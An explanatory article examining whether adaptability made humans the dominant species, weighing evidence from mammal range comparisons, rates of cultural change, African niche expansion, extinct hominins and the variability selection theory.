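# Human adaptability, human dominance and the human being as a universal labourer

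## What is the claim that adaptability made humans dominant?

Adaptability is the ability to cope with new conditions, or to learn new tasks, without genetic change. Humans are unusually adaptable. People live in nearly every land habitat, from the Kalahari desert to the coast of Greenland, and a child born in either place could grow up to hunt seals, drive a bus or keep accounts. One explanation of human success is that this general flexibility, more than any single talent such as speech or toolmaking, made humans the dominant species.

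The argument starts from the ecological claim that humans dominate the Earth because they can adapt to almost anything. The second claim, which is economic, is that the same adaptability lets someone put their labour to almost any use. Such a worker can be called a "universal labourer", though the term has no settled definition or known originator and could one day fit machines as well as people.

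Either of these steps could be true without the other. Humans might owe their dominance to language, for example, and still be versatile workers. Or the species might be flexible while individual adults are not, which would undermine the economic step even if the ecological one were correct.

Rob Boyd, who studies cultural evolution, summarises the ecological step of the argument in Arizona State University's *Being human*. He says that no other animal adapts to as wide a range of habitats as humans do, and that humans manage this by learning from each other.

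### Niches, generalists and culture

*Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* uses the classical definition of a species' niche: the set of conditions, physical and biological, under which it can survive and reproduce fast enough to keep its numbers up. Niche breadth is the range of those conditions. Specialists do well under few conditions, while generalists do tolerably under many. The koala is a specialist because it eats almost nothing but eucalyptus leaves. The raccoon, a generalist, eats berries, insects, eggs and small animals, and lives across most of North and Central America. Most species fall between the two.

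The idea of a niche is a little hard to apply to humans, because they change their surroundings so much. An Inuit hunter in skin clothing is not exactly tolerating the Arctic winter, since the air next to the hunter's body is warm. This could count as a broad niche or as a narrow one that people carry with them, depending partly on how a niche is defined. Either way, human niche breadth depends on equipment and know-how as well as on bodies.

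Most of that know-how is cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, fairly weak individual intelligence can produce very sophisticated results if a population keeps inventing and selecting ideas for long enough. Even objects as simple as the paper clip and the dinner fork developed through a series of worse versions.

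Culture in this sense works as a second system of inheritance alongside the genes, as the anthropologist Charles Perreault describes it in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012). A better harpoon can spread through a camp in a few seasons, while a thicker layer of body fat would take many generations to evolve.

### Dominant by what measure?

CARTA, a research centre in San Diego devoted to human origins, defines a dominant species in its entry *Ecological Dominance* as one that succeeds in its environment and has relative control over it. In practice, researchers measure dominance by range, total weight, share of resources or effect on other species, and the ranking depends on which measure they use.

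Geographic range is the oldest measure of dominance and the one most favourable to humans. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man and Selection in Relation to Sex*, called man "the most dominant animal that has ever appeared on this earth", and immediately went on to discuss how widely the species had spread. Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet* (2026), reporting on Perreault's study *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion* (2026), gives the current range as about 51 million square miles (130 million square kilometres). That roughly matches the world's total land area, which the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025) gives as 13 billion hectares. The grey wolf, which has the second-largest range among mammals, covers about half as much, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster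 than genetic evolution can explain*.

By weight, humans make up 36% of the world's mammal biomass (the combined weight of all living mammals), slightly less than cattle at 38% but far more than wild mammals at 5%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). Whether humans or cattle rank first depends largely on the average body weight assumed for a person. The census behind those shares, summarised in the Weizmann Institute of Science's *The Weight of Responsibility* (2023), assumed 50 kilograms and put humans at 390 million tonnes and cattle at 420 million. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, assumed about 54 kilograms and got 430 million tonnes for humans, which would put them narrowly ahead.

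When the comparison extends beyond mammals, other organisms far outweigh humans. Wild land animals, including insects, worms and other invertebrates, together weigh about ten times as much as humans. Bacteria and similar microbes weigh around 200 billion tonnes, more than 400 times as much as humans.

Rosenberg and colleagues also propose a measure called biomass movement, which is a species' total weight multiplied by the distance it actively travels in a year. By this measure, humans return to first place on land. They total about 4,000 gigatonne-kilometres a year, most of it in cars and on motorcycles, compared with perhaps 100 for all wild land animals together. Marine animals total about 30,000, down from nearer 80,000 in 1850, and commercial fishing and whaling account for most of the fall.

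Measuring dominance by land use gives yet another answer. In 2023 farming took up 4.8 billion hectares, over a third of all land, with 1.6 billion under crops and 3.2 billion under permanent meadow and pasture. Whether the rest counts as human-dominated depends on the threshold used. Theobald, Oakleaf and colleagues (2025), in *Global extent and change in human modification of terrestrial ecosystems*, mapped the effects of industrial activity and found high modification on 10% of land around 2022, moderate on 20%, low on 27% and very low on the remaining 43%. Evidently, a species can range over nearly all land and still leave much of it largely unmodified.

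Cattle are so numerous because people breed and feed them, which makes their total weight better evidence of human dominance than of their own. For the argument about adaptability, control over other species and land is probably the most important measure of dominance, and range is its most convenient proxy.

Control is harder to measure, but its effects show in the decline of other animals. Our World in Data cites estimates that wild mammal biomass has fallen by roughly 85% over the past 100,000 years. *Destructive by nature?*, an essay on the extinction of mammoths and mastodons, describes humans as having been "hyper-dominant" for at least 50,000 years, since long before farming. The essay openly assumes that humans caused those extinctions, so it doesn't prove that they did.

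The date at which dominance began also depends on how dominance is measured, and this affects the argument itself. CARTA says it probably began about 1.8 million years ago, with *Homo erectus*, an earlier member of the human lineage. Measured by weight, dominance is very recent. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that in the 1850s wild mammals still weighed about as much as humans and their domestic mammals together, some 200 million tonnes each. Humans and their domestic mammals have since grown to about 1,100 million tonnes, while the total weight of wild mammals has more than halved.

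Adaptability can only explain dominance that came after it. Perreault and Jonathan Paige date the rapid build-up of technical knowledge to around 600,000 years ago, according to Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). If adaptability rests on cumulative culture, that is early enough to explain the spread of modern humans but over a million years too late to explain that of *Homo erectus*. In CARTA's account, some dominance came first: once hominins (members of the human lineage after its split from that of chimpanzees) had some mastery over nature, their main competitors were each other, and this rivalry favoured sharper social minds. The claim that adaptability made humans dominant is therefore better limited to the later kind of dominance, the worldwide range and control of the last 50,000 years or so.

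### An Inuit and a Kalahari forager change places

"Humans are adaptable" can mean that each person, each community, or the species as a whole is adaptable. To distinguish these meanings, suppose an Inuit couple in Greenland and a forager couple in the Kalahari exchange newborn daughters.

We can reasonably expect both girls to do fine. The one born in the desert grows up sewing skins and reading sea ice, and the other learns which roots hold water. Each arrived without this knowledge but able to learn it from the people around her, and that ability is adaptability in the individual.

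The exchange would fail if the two peoples had become biologically specialised for their homes, but the evidence suggests that they have done so little, if at all. Scientific American notes that all eight billion humans together are less genetically diverse than single populations of chimpanzees. *Evidence of different climatic adaptation strategies in humans and non-human primates* compares the skulls of prehistoric people from across Japan with those of macaques from similar settings. Both species varied by about the same amount, but skull shape followed the climate closely in the macaques and not at all in the humans, perhaps because clothing, shelter and other behaviour protected them. The study covers only one part of the skeleton in one archipelago. It also accepts that human body size and shape vary somewhat with climate, as they do in primates generally, so each girl's build might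 be slightly unsuited to her new climate.

In a second version of the story, the two women grow up at home and change places at thirty. Perreault guesses in Scientific American that Kalahari hunter-gatherers might not last long in Greenland, nor the Inuit in the Kalahari. The women have the same brains as in the first version but lack the local know-how, which belongs to the group. Arizona State University's *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019) gives kayaks in the Arctic and fishing weirs in the Amazon as examples of the specialised tools that make life in such places possible.

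How the newcomer fares depends largely on whether the hosts take her in. If they feed and teach her, she probably lives and becomes reasonably competent. If she is alone, she has to invent Arctic clothing before her first winter, and cleverness may not be enough. Bitter manioc, a root crop that contains cyanide, shows why. People make it edible by long leaching and toasting, but the amounts of cyanide that do lasting harm are too small to taste. A clever newcomer who tried a shortcut would notice nothing wrong when she ate it. The group's practice protects people who could not have worked out the reason for it, and it sometimes has to persist despite their attempts to improve it.

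Neither woman can live in both places unaided, and neither can her community. The species can because it is made up of groups that know different things. Arizona State University sums up Perreault's finding as "globally generalist as a species while locally specialized", and some researchers call such a species a "generalist specialist". *Ecology of a widespread large omnivore, Homo sapiens* simply calls humans a habitat generalist. These descriptions are compatible as long as "generalist" is understood to describe the species and not each person in it.

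The wide spread of human settlement is therefore weaker evidence of adaptability than it looks, because a species of rigid local breeds, each born to one way of life, could spread just as widely. Human newborns, unlike those of such a species, could be exchanged between groups and learn the way of life of the group that raised them. The ecological step in the argument therefore depends on the individual's ability to learn, given a group to learn from.

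This distinction matters even more for the economic step, because employers hire individuals, mostly adults. The example of the newborns supports the idea that almost anyone could have trained for almost any job. A miner whose pit has closed is more like the woman of thirty. The miner can still learn, but learning takes time and help from people who already know the work, so how universal a human labourer is depends a great deal on how hard it is to get both.

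### The rival explanations

Several older explanations attribute human dominance to a single capacity. Perhaps the most familiar is language, which lets people describe places, animals and methods accurately enough for the next generation to build on what they know. Another is cooperation, since people who share food, childcare and hunting can live where a lone forager would starve. Upright walking freed the hands to carry things and make tools, and a list of human traits in Quartz treats this as the change on which everything later depended. The same list includes fire, citing the anthropologist Richard Wrangham's argument that cooking drew more energy from food and so allowed a smaller gut and a larger brain. According to Arizona State University's 2019 article, most scholars favour raw intelligence, on the view that people reason better about cause and effect than other animals and so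 invent better tools.

Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter and was not involved in Perreault's study, thinks culture was probably a key to human success. But Mesoudi allows that the real cause could be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture of them. Andrea Manica, a zoologist at Cambridge, co-wrote Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues' *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal* (2025). "It probably was not just one magical adaptation," Manica told The New York Times (2025) about that study. According to Manica, people about 70,000 years ago were learning different skills for different places and so becoming "the ultimate generalist".

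Adaptability may not compete with these capacities as an explanation. If language makes people adaptable, then both explanations are true and one is more detailed. The adaptability claim also risks being circular, by saying that humans live in many habitats because they are able to. For the claim to be substantial, its defenders have to measure flexibility independently of the range it is supposed to explain, and then show that the general ability had effects that no single capacity would have had. The example of the exchanged newborns doesn't help with that, because both girls would have had language, hands, clever brains and a cooperative band around a fire wherever they grew up.

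## How much more adaptable are humans than other species?

Researchers have tried to measure human adaptability by comparing humans with other mammals, human tools with animal bodies, and later humans with earlier ones. The results leave little doubt that humans are far more adaptable than a typical mammal, though estimates of the gap vary enormously. It is harder to show that *Homo sapiens* was much more adaptable than its extinct relatives.

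### The average mammal as a yardstick

The most ambitious estimate comes from Perreault's 2026 study of how humans spread. Perreault estimated that an ordinary group of mammals, adapting only through its genes, would have needed about 88 million years to cover as much land as humans do. Scientific American reports that the group would have split into some 2,200 species by then. *Homo sapiens* covered that much land in roughly 300,000 years and is still one species. The ratio of the two times is about 290, hence the magazine's "300 times faster".

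Perreault combined range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammal into maps for larger groups with a common ancestor (genera, families and orders). The map for the dog family, for instance, would join the ranges of wolves, foxes, jackals and their relatives. Perreault used three rough indicators of how much each group had evolved: its age, its number of species and the spread of its body sizes. Perreault modelled how range size relates to each indicator, then used the models to estimate the age, number of species and variety of body sizes that a mammal group with a range as large as the human one would normally have.

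Perreault reasons that mammals usually adapt to a new habitat by changing biologically. Foxes that move onto the tundra evolve thicker fur and smaller ears over many generations, and may become a separate species. Humans who moved there sewed coats. If humans spread across the same territory with far less biological change, they must have adapted in some other way, and Perreault thinks it was through culture.

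Both figures are extreme by mammalian standards. Rodents, the largest order, have around 2,500 species, and a group would need nearly that many to have a range as large as that of humans. The other figure, 88 million years, is longer than the time since the dinosaurs died out. Few living orders of mammals are that old, so the estimate probably lies near the edge of the data, where a fitted curve is least reliable.

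Arizona State University's announcement gives the typical wild mammal species a range of about 64 square miles. That figure is almost certainly a mistake, since a single wolf pack can use more land than that.

### What the estimate takes for granted

The method depends on a reasonably strong link between a group's range and its evolutionary history. For age, at least, the link seems real but weak. *Evolutionary age correlates with range size across plants and animals* covers 26,345 lineages and finds that older species have larger ranges, but a species one standard deviation older than another has a range only about 0.16 standard deviations larger. It found no significant effect among marine mammals. These results are for single species, and the link may be stronger for the genera, families and orders that Perreault used. Even so, some old groups have very few species. The aardvark, for example,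 is the only living species in its order.

When range depends only weakly on age, estimating age from range magnifies errors in the relationship. Suppose, for illustration, that range grew with the cube root of age. A group would then need eight times as long to double its range. If range grew with the fourth root instead, it would need sixteen times as long. A small error in the curve can therefore shift the estimated time by tens of millions of years.

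The data also record each group's age rather than how long it took to spread. A family that filled its continents in ten million years and then spread no further for another forty million is recorded as fifty million years old, whereas humans enter the comparison just after finishing their expansion. This probably makes other mammals look slower to spread than they were, perhaps by a lot.

Modern maps are also an imperfect record of where mammals have lived. *The present does not reflect the past* compares fossil sites with present ranges for 127 families of land mammals and finds that 65 of them have fossils more than 1,000 kilometres outside their modern range. Camels and horses, for example, first evolved in North America. Some families have moved and others have lost part of their range, in some cases because people hunted them. To the extent that humans have reduced the ranges of other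 mammals, Perreault's comparison overstates how much more adaptable humans are.

The ratio also depends on when the count starts. Perreault counts from the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, but the species inherited tools and habits from earlier hominins. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, dates the first archaeological evidence of hominin culture to about 3.3 million years ago and thinks its roots go deeper. Counting from that date would cut the ratio from about 290 to 27, which is still large. The title of Perreault's study gives the difference as "more than two orders of magnitude", or over a hundredfold, which holds only if the relevant start was within the last 880,000 years.

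The grey wolf is perhaps the most awkward case for this comparison. It is a single species, probably no more than about a million years old, and it covers half as much land as humans. Wolves live on Arctic tundra and in Arabian deserts without anything like human culture. Judging by the average mammal, they too should have needed much longer to spread so widely. The 300-fold gap would therefore be much smaller if humans were compared with wolves instead of the average mammal. Humans have still spread further than wolves, which never colonised the Amazon or the Congo basin.

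Introduced species offer a more direct test of flexibility. When people release mammals on a new continent, the animals mostly stay in the kind of climate they came from. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* describes expansion into new conditions as "rare and modest", and reports that many of the animals had not yet occupied all the land that suited them. This doesn't prove that they couldn't adapt, because most introductions are recent and a population with suitable land still to fill is under little pressure to move into harsher conditions. But it is what we'd expect if niche breadth in mammals changes slowly. Humans, by contrast, spread into rainforest, desert and ice within a few thousand years of arriving in new continents.

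### Do tools change faster than bodies?

If culture lets humans adapt quickly, tools should change faster than animal bodies do. Perreault tested this in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* by comparing 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 in living and fossil animals. The artefact data included the length of stone points, the depth of pit houses and the thickness of window glass. The artefacts changed faster, which wasn't obvious in advance, because Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while Darwin's finches in the Galápagos change measurably from one year to the next.

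Perreault measured change in darwins, a unit that biologists use for comparing features of different sizes:

rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| ÷ t

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average size of a feature at the start and the end, and t is the time between them in millions of years. If the arrowheads in a valley lengthen from 50 to 55 millimetres in a century, the rate is about 950 darwins. If they shrink back to 50 millimetres over the next century, the rate across the two centuries is zero, even though the arrowheads changed by 5 millimetres in each century.

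Reversals like this are one reason measured rates fall as the interval gets longer. Another is that a leg or an arrowhead can only change so much before it stops working, while the time that the change is divided by keeps growing. Biologists already knew of this pattern in animals, and Perreault also found it in artefacts. The pattern explains at least part of why technology appears to speed up towards the present, since archaeologists tend to measure recent changes over shorter intervals.

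A fair comparison therefore has to use equal intervals of time. Over one year, the typical animal feature changes by about 1.4% and the typical artefact by 2.2%. Over a thousand years, the figures are 6% and 42%. Culture also changes faster when Perreault measures time in generations, counting a human generation as 20 years. So people, who breed slowly, can change their equipment on timescales over which only short-lived animals can change by natural selection.

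This earlier finding weakens the later one if "300 times faster" means a ratio of speeds. That figure compares 300,000 years of human history with 88 million years of mammal evolution, and any process looks slower when measured over a longer interval. When the intervals are equal, Perreault's 2012 rates show culture changing 1.5 times as fast as biology over one year and nearly 6 times as fast over a thousand. Extending the fitted lines to 300,000 years gives a factor of about 17, though that is far beyond what the artefact data can support.

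The estimate that mammals take 88 million years to spread that far could still be roughly right. A gain and a later loss in a single feature cancel out, but a new species on the tundra adds to its group's range without removing its relatives from the savanna. The interval effect may therefore be weaker for ranges than for arrowheads, though nobody seems to have measured how strong it is.

Some biases instead make cultural change look slower than it was. When one style of pot abruptly replaces another, archaeologists often can't tell whether the locals changed their methods or new people moved in, so Perreault thinks the sample probably misses some of the fastest cultural changes. In a 2018 paper, Perreault argued that time-averaging, the mixing of objects of different ages in one deposit, also lowers measured rates.

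A bigger limitation for measuring adaptability is that change and adaptation are different things. The sample includes the diameter of clay pipe stems in New England, which surely had little effect on survival. Swords that stayed nearly identical for 700 years may only mean that the smiths had a good method. Perreault deliberately mixed useful and arbitrary features because separating them is difficult. He also says it is unclear how far the results extend to social norms or political institutions. The study shows that human technology can change quickly enough to keep up with a shifting environment, but not how often people used that speed to adapt.

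### Into the forest and the desert

Comparing people with their own ancestors avoids many of these problems, because the animal stays roughly the same. Hallett and colleagues matched dated archaeological traces of people in Africa with reconstructions of the local climate at the time. They then fitted two kinds of model. In the fixed-niche model, people could tolerate the same conditions throughout, so their range changed only when the climate did. In the changing-niche model, the conditions they could tolerate could also change.

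In the changing-niche model, the habitable area grew substantially from about 70,000 years ago, especially in West, Central and North Africa, and again from about 29,000 years ago, until it covered most of the continent. The fixed-niche model assumed that if people could live in the Congo forest 20,000 years ago, they could also live there 120,000 years ago. It therefore placed people across nearly all of Africa from the start and showed no such growth, so Hallett and colleagues attribute the growth to a broader niche. A second set of climate simulations gave similar results.

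The demanding new habitats included the equatorial forests of West and Central Africa, the Sahara and the Sahel, according to the University of Cambridge. It suggests that long-distance social networks may have helped people live there, since people in contact with distant groups can learn more skills. Manica guessed in The New York Times that this process reinforced itself, because people who settled the harsh land between two populations also brought those populations into contact.

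This is some of the best evidence available for the argument about adaptability, because it measures how broad the human niche was at different times and separates that from changes in climate. It also implies that flexibility grew within the species. *Homo sapiens* had existed for over 200,000 years, with much the same body, before this expansion began, so being human wasn't enough by itself to let people live in forests and deserts.

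The archaeological record is the weak point. Acidic forest soils destroy bone, and archaeologists have dug far less in Central Africa than in the south and east of the continent. The lack of early sites in the rainforest could mean that people didn't live there, or just that their remains haven't survived or been excavated. Statistics can't entirely fix this, because a model fitted to known sites will treat a region with few of them as one that people avoided.

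A find from Côte d'Ivoire justifies the worry. In 2025, Eslem Ben Arous and colleagues reported stone tools about 150,000 years old at Bété I, where plant remains indicate that the area was wet tropical forest at the time. Some people evidently lived in West African rainforest about 80,000 years before the expansion that Hallett and colleagues describe. Hallett and colleagues' result may still hold if the change around 70,000 years ago was in how widely and regularly people used forests, since one early site might represent a small population that later vanished. But the date of the first move into the forest is now much less certain, and more digging could easily push it back again.

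### Generalist specialists

The archaeologists Patrick Roberts and Brian Stewart proposed the idea of the generalist specialist in 2018, after reviewing evidence from about 300,000 to 12,000 years ago. The idea helps to explain how Inuit and Kalahari foragers can belong to one adaptable species. Roberts and Stewart argued that researchers had spent too much effort looking for the first art or symbolic object, and should instead study the range of environments *Homo sapiens* lived in and how it lived there.

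An ordinary generalist such as the raccoon lives in much the same way everywhere, eating whatever it finds. Roberts and Stewart argued that humans were unusual because they settled in a great variety of places and then became expert at living in some of the most difficult. In the rainforests of Sri Lanka, for instance, people were living largely on monkeys and giant squirrels by about 45,000 years ago. Catching small, fast animals high in the trees takes skills that would be little use on a grassland. Hominides' *Homo sapiens, unique généraliste-spécialiste* (2018) describes humans as "tous terrains", or all-terrain.

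Perreault's 2026 study compared the territories of cultural groups with the ranges of mammal species to test a consequence of this idea. If each group specialises in its own surroundings, its territory should be small and fairly uniform, even though the species as a whole lives all over the world. Human groups can differ in culture while living side by side, whereas biological species usually have to be geographically separate to diverge in this way, because interbreeding keeps mixing their genes. Perreault expected groups with a shared language to have "smaller and therefore more ecologically specific ranges than biological species" (quoted in WSWS's *How humans’ capacity for cultural adaptation allowed them to spread*, 2026).

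The comparison supported this, but a small territory is ambiguous evidence for specialisation. A group may stop at a river because its methods don't work on the far side, or because the people there would fight. Neighbouring groups can also speak different languages but live in almost exactly the same way. The Sri Lankan hunters are stronger evidence, since their food remains show what they did.

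Roberts and Stewart also thought that earlier and related hominins, including *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals, had mostly kept to mixtures of woodland and grassland, and that only *Homo sapiens* had specialised in extreme environments. New finds could contradict this part of their proposal most easily.

### The hominins that died out

If adaptability includes surviving changes of climate, *Homo erectus* has a better record than *Homo sapiens*. It lasted nearly two million years, more than six times as long as *Homo sapiens* has so far. IFLScience's *Oldest Ever Homo Erectus Fossils Dating To 2 Million Years Old* (2026) reports fossils somewhat older than the 1.8 million years that CARTA gives for the beginning of human dominance, and the species survived in Java until a little over 100,000 years ago. It also travelled far, and the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Early human ancestor’s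 journey to Asia happened sooner than believed* (2026) describes evidence that it reached China much earlier than researchers had thought.

*Homo erectus* could also cope with dry country. In 2025, Julio Mercader and colleagues described a site at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania where the species lived in semi-desert about a million years ago. Groups there kept returning to places with fresh water, which suggests that they knew the area and planned around it. This doesn't make them desert specialists in Roberts and Stewart's sense, because they may have survived by staying near water rather than by adapting to the desert itself. Still, the division between *Homo sapiens* in extreme environments and other hominins in woodland is less clear than it looked in 2018.

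This also matters for the 300-fold estimate, because cumulative culture can't explain all of the present human range. *Homo erectus* spread across much of Africa and Asia before technical knowledge began to build up quickly. The evidence for cumulative culture's role is stronger in places where *Homo erectus* left no known trace, such as the Arctic, Australia and the Americas.

Even high altitude wasn't exclusive to *Homo sapiens*. A 2020 study co-written by Perreault found Denisovan DNA in the sediments of Baishiya Karst Cave on the Tibetan Plateau. The Denisovans were a sister group of the Neanderthals and are known mainly from DNA. Modern Tibetans carry a gene variant that helps them cope with thin air, apparently inherited from Denisovans. Cultural explanations of the human range must therefore allow for exceptions like this one, where people settled an extreme habitat partly through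 genetic adaptation.

All of these relatives died out, but it is hard to show that the Neanderthals, at least, were less adaptable than *Homo sapiens*. They lived through severe ice-age climate swings in Europe and western Asia, and *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* notes that their culture seems to have accelerated late in their history, at about the same time as ours. If so, the acceleration of human culture about 50,000 years ago probably wasn't caused by a mutation in one species. The same paper favours an unusually unstable climate as the cause, but the Neanderthals faced that climate too.

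Population size may have mattered more than individual ability. Larger populations can keep more skills alive, and better skills can support larger populations. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes how this feedback can produce two stable outcomes, a small population with simple culture or a large one with complex culture. Two species with equally capable members could end up in different states because one started with more people or lost fewer in hard times. The larger population would then spread and displace the smaller one. On this account, Neanderthals might have disappeared even though they were individually as adaptable as modern humans.

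## When does natural selection favour a generalist?

Most animals have little flexibility, even though it seems useful. A koala that could digest more than eucalyptus, for example, could presumably live in more places. The usual explanation is that being a generalist also has disadvantages. Natural selection should then favour a generalist only where conditions change enough, and in the right way, for the benefits of flexibility to outweigh those disadvantages.

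### What generality costs

Some of the disadvantages of being a generalist are physical. Fur thick enough for the tundra overheats an animal on the savanna, and teeth that grind grass well are bad at slicing meat. An animal that can manage both climates or both diets will usually lose to a specialist in either one.

Flexible behaviour avoids part of this trade-off, since the same brain can learn to hunt seals or dig for roots. But brain tissue uses a lot of energy for its weight. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, by Peter Richerson and Rob Boyd, discusses a theory that human ancestors met this demand by evolving a shorter gut, since gut tissue also uses a lot of energy.

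A large brain also takes years to grow and fill with skills. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, hunters bring in the most food some time after their strength has peaked, apparently because hunting well takes so long to learn. Someone has to feed the learners in the meantime, and a mother with a slow-growing child can't have many other children.

The biologists Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik argue that this sets a limit on brain size, the "grey ceiling", above which a species would breed so slowly that it risked dying out. The ceiling tends to be higher for birds than for mammals, because bird fathers often help to raise the young. Other great ape mothers get very little help, whereas human mothers get a lot from fathers, grandmothers and others, and the shortest interval between human births is only about half that of other apes. A human child's flexibility therefore depends on the effort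 of several adults.

### Wet years and dry years

A simple example shows when the benefits of being a generalist outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose that wet and dry years are equally likely. The population of a wet-weather specialist is multiplied by 2 in a wet year and by 0.3 in a dry one, while that of a generalist is multiplied by 1.1 in both.

The specialist looks better on average, since the mean of 2.0 and 0.3 is 1.15. But populations grow by multiplication, so a bad year shrinks everything that the good years built up. A hundred specialists become 200 after a wet year and 60 after the dry year that follows, while a hundred generalists become 110 and then 121. The right average here is the geometric mean, which for two equally likely outcomes is the square root of their product:

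specialist: √(2.0 × 0.3) ≈ 0.77

generalist: √(1.1 × 1.1) = 1.1

After twenty years, ten of them wet, the hundred specialists have dwindled to less than one animal and the generalists number about 670. The figure of 1.15 correctly describes the specialists' growth averaged over every possible run of weather. By that average they would number about 1,600 after twenty years, but only because a few very lucky runs produce enormous populations, while in a typical run they die out.

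If every year is wet, a hundred specialists become 102,400 in ten years, while a hundred generalists become 259. With these growth rates, the specialist grows faster whenever more than about 68% of years are wet. Some variability therefore isn't enough to favour the generalist; the dry years have to be fairly common or very bad.

They also have to affect nearly everyone at once. Suppose instead that half the land is wet and half is dry every year, and that the young scatter across both at random. The specialist population then multiplies by 1.15 every year, because its losses on dry land and gains on wet land happen in the same year, and it narrowly beats the generalist.

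The length of the spells matters too. If the land can hold only so many animals and the two types start out equal in number, ten wet years in a row leave roughly one generalist for every 400 specialists. A wet spell of several thousand years could easily eliminate the generalists before the drought in which they would have done well. Natural selection can't preserve a trait because it will be useful later, which is a serious problem for the best-known theory of how humans became adaptable.

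### Variability selection

Rick Potts, a palaeoanthropologist at the Smithsonian Institution, proposed the theory of variability selection in 1996. He argued that human ancestors evolved in response to the instability itself of their surroundings. As East African landscapes changed repeatedly between lake, forest and grassland, genes suited to any one of them kept losing their advantage, and genes that helped their owners adjust to change became more common over time. Before Potts proposed the theory, he and most other researchers had thought that human ancestors evolved to suit gradually drying surroundings, according to Scientific American's *Humans May Be the Most Adaptive Species*.

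Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, acknowledge that part of this is controversial, because the flexible type can be at a disadvantage in each particular habitat and is supposed to come out ahead only over many changes. They point to experiments in which bacteria that were worse competitors at first still won in a variable environment because they had more potential to adapt. They also accept that the unstable period has to be long, since an early return to stable conditions could stop the process.

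The theory's two main predictions are that important new adaptations appeared and spread when the climate was unusually unstable, and that they helped hominins live in unfamiliar places.

To test the first, Potts and Faith worked out when East Africa's climate should have been least stable. A wobble in the Earth's axis strengthens and then weakens the tropical rains over about 20,000 years. The effect is larger when the Earth's orbit is more elongated, which happens in cycles of roughly 100,000 and 400,000 years. Potts and Faith used these cycles to predict 32 unstable periods in the past five million years, and concentrated on the eight longest, each lasting more than 192,000 years.

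The geological record matches the predictions reasonably well. The variability of dust in the Arabian Sea rose or fell as predicted at 53 of 60 changes between stable and unstable periods. Mud in the eastern Mediterranean, which darkens when the Nile brings down more water, matched the predictions at only 37 of 59. At Olorgesailie in southern Kenya, 21 of the 30 major changes in the landscape over 700,000 years happened within one unstable period of about 200,000 years.

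Potts and Faith then compared the eight periods with the dates of events in human evolution. Since the periods cover 43% of the five million years, some events would fall inside them by chance, so they also shuffled the dates at random 5,000 times.

| Events | Number in the eight periods | Shuffles that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| First appearances of hominin species | 8 of 9 | 2.4% |
| New stone-tool industries and migrations out of Africa | 6 of 7 | 4.1% |
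| Last appearances of hominin species | 4 of 7 | 69% |

New species and new tools therefore fit the theory. Extinctions don't, which is a slight problem because specialists should have struggled in unstable periods.

For the second prediction, Potts and Faith looked at the Nihewan Basin in northern China, where toolmakers had arrived by 1.66 million years ago. Pollen from around the layers with tools ranges from mostly dry grassland plants to almost entirely woodland ones, so these early migrants evidently weren't just following one habitat as it spread.

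Until about 500,000 years ago, people at Olorgesailie made large handaxes, mostly from rock found within 5 kilometres. By 320,000 years ago their successors were making smaller and more varied tools, using pigments, and getting obsidian from 25 to 95 kilometres away, probably through exchange with other groups. Erosion has removed the layers in between. Potts, Dommain and colleagues (2020), in *Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution*, filled the gap in the climate record with a 139-metre sediment core drilled about 24 kilometres away. The core shows that supplies of fresh water, grass and woodland began to fluctuate more from about 400,000 years ago, partly because earthquakes and faulting had broken up the landscape.

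Records of more than 150 hunter-gatherer societies show that recent foragers tend to respond to unpredictable supplies by investing in better tools, ranging more widely and relying on distant allies. This makes it plausible that a less stable climate led to the similar changes at Olorgesailie. But the core fills the gap in the climate record, not the one in the site's archaeological record, so nobody can tell whether the new tools there came before or after the climate became less stable.

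### Objections from dates and from other animals

The matches between climate and evolution rest on few events, with dates that researchers often revise. If one first appearance moved out of its unstable period, the result for species would probably stop being statistically significant, and the same goes for the tools. Faith has since become more sceptical of this kind of evidence. In *Rethinking the ecological drivers of hominin evolution*, he, Du and colleagues warn against inferring causes from matching dates, and note that hominin fossils come from less than 1–2% of Africa's land. They cite an estimate that the origin and extinction dates of hominin species are uncertain by about half a million years on average, which is longer than any of Potts and Faith's unstable periods. This makes 8 out of 9 much less impressive, but it doesn't refute the theory, because random errors should blur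 a real pattern more often than they create a false one.

Even a perfect match would leave another explanation open. Scientific American's *New Twist Added to the Role of Culture in Human Evolution* argues that climate swings sped up human evolution by breaking populations into small, isolated groups, in which new genes and habits can take hold quickly. New species would then appear in unstable periods whether or not natural selection favoured flexibility. The article adds that new types of tool appeared only at intervals of hundreds of thousands of years, and that hominins seem to have responded to most changes by using old tools for new purposes. That could itself count as flexibility, though it leaves little trace.

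A more basic objection is that antelopes, pigs and baboons lived through the same climate. Potts has said that variability selection can apply to any species, so its effects should be visible in other mammals. *Plio-Pleistocene environmental variability in Africa and its implications for mammalian evolution* (Cohen, Du and colleagues, 2022) tested this by combining 17 climate records from Africa and its surroundings and comparing them with the fossils of large mammals in eastern Africa, mostly antelopes and their relatives. The climate became more variable over the past 3.5 million years, but the rates at which species appeared and died out showed no significant link to that variability. Hominin fossils were too rare for the method, according to the University of Arizona's account of the work, *Climatic variability might not drive evolutionary change as much as previously thought* (Stolte,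 2022).

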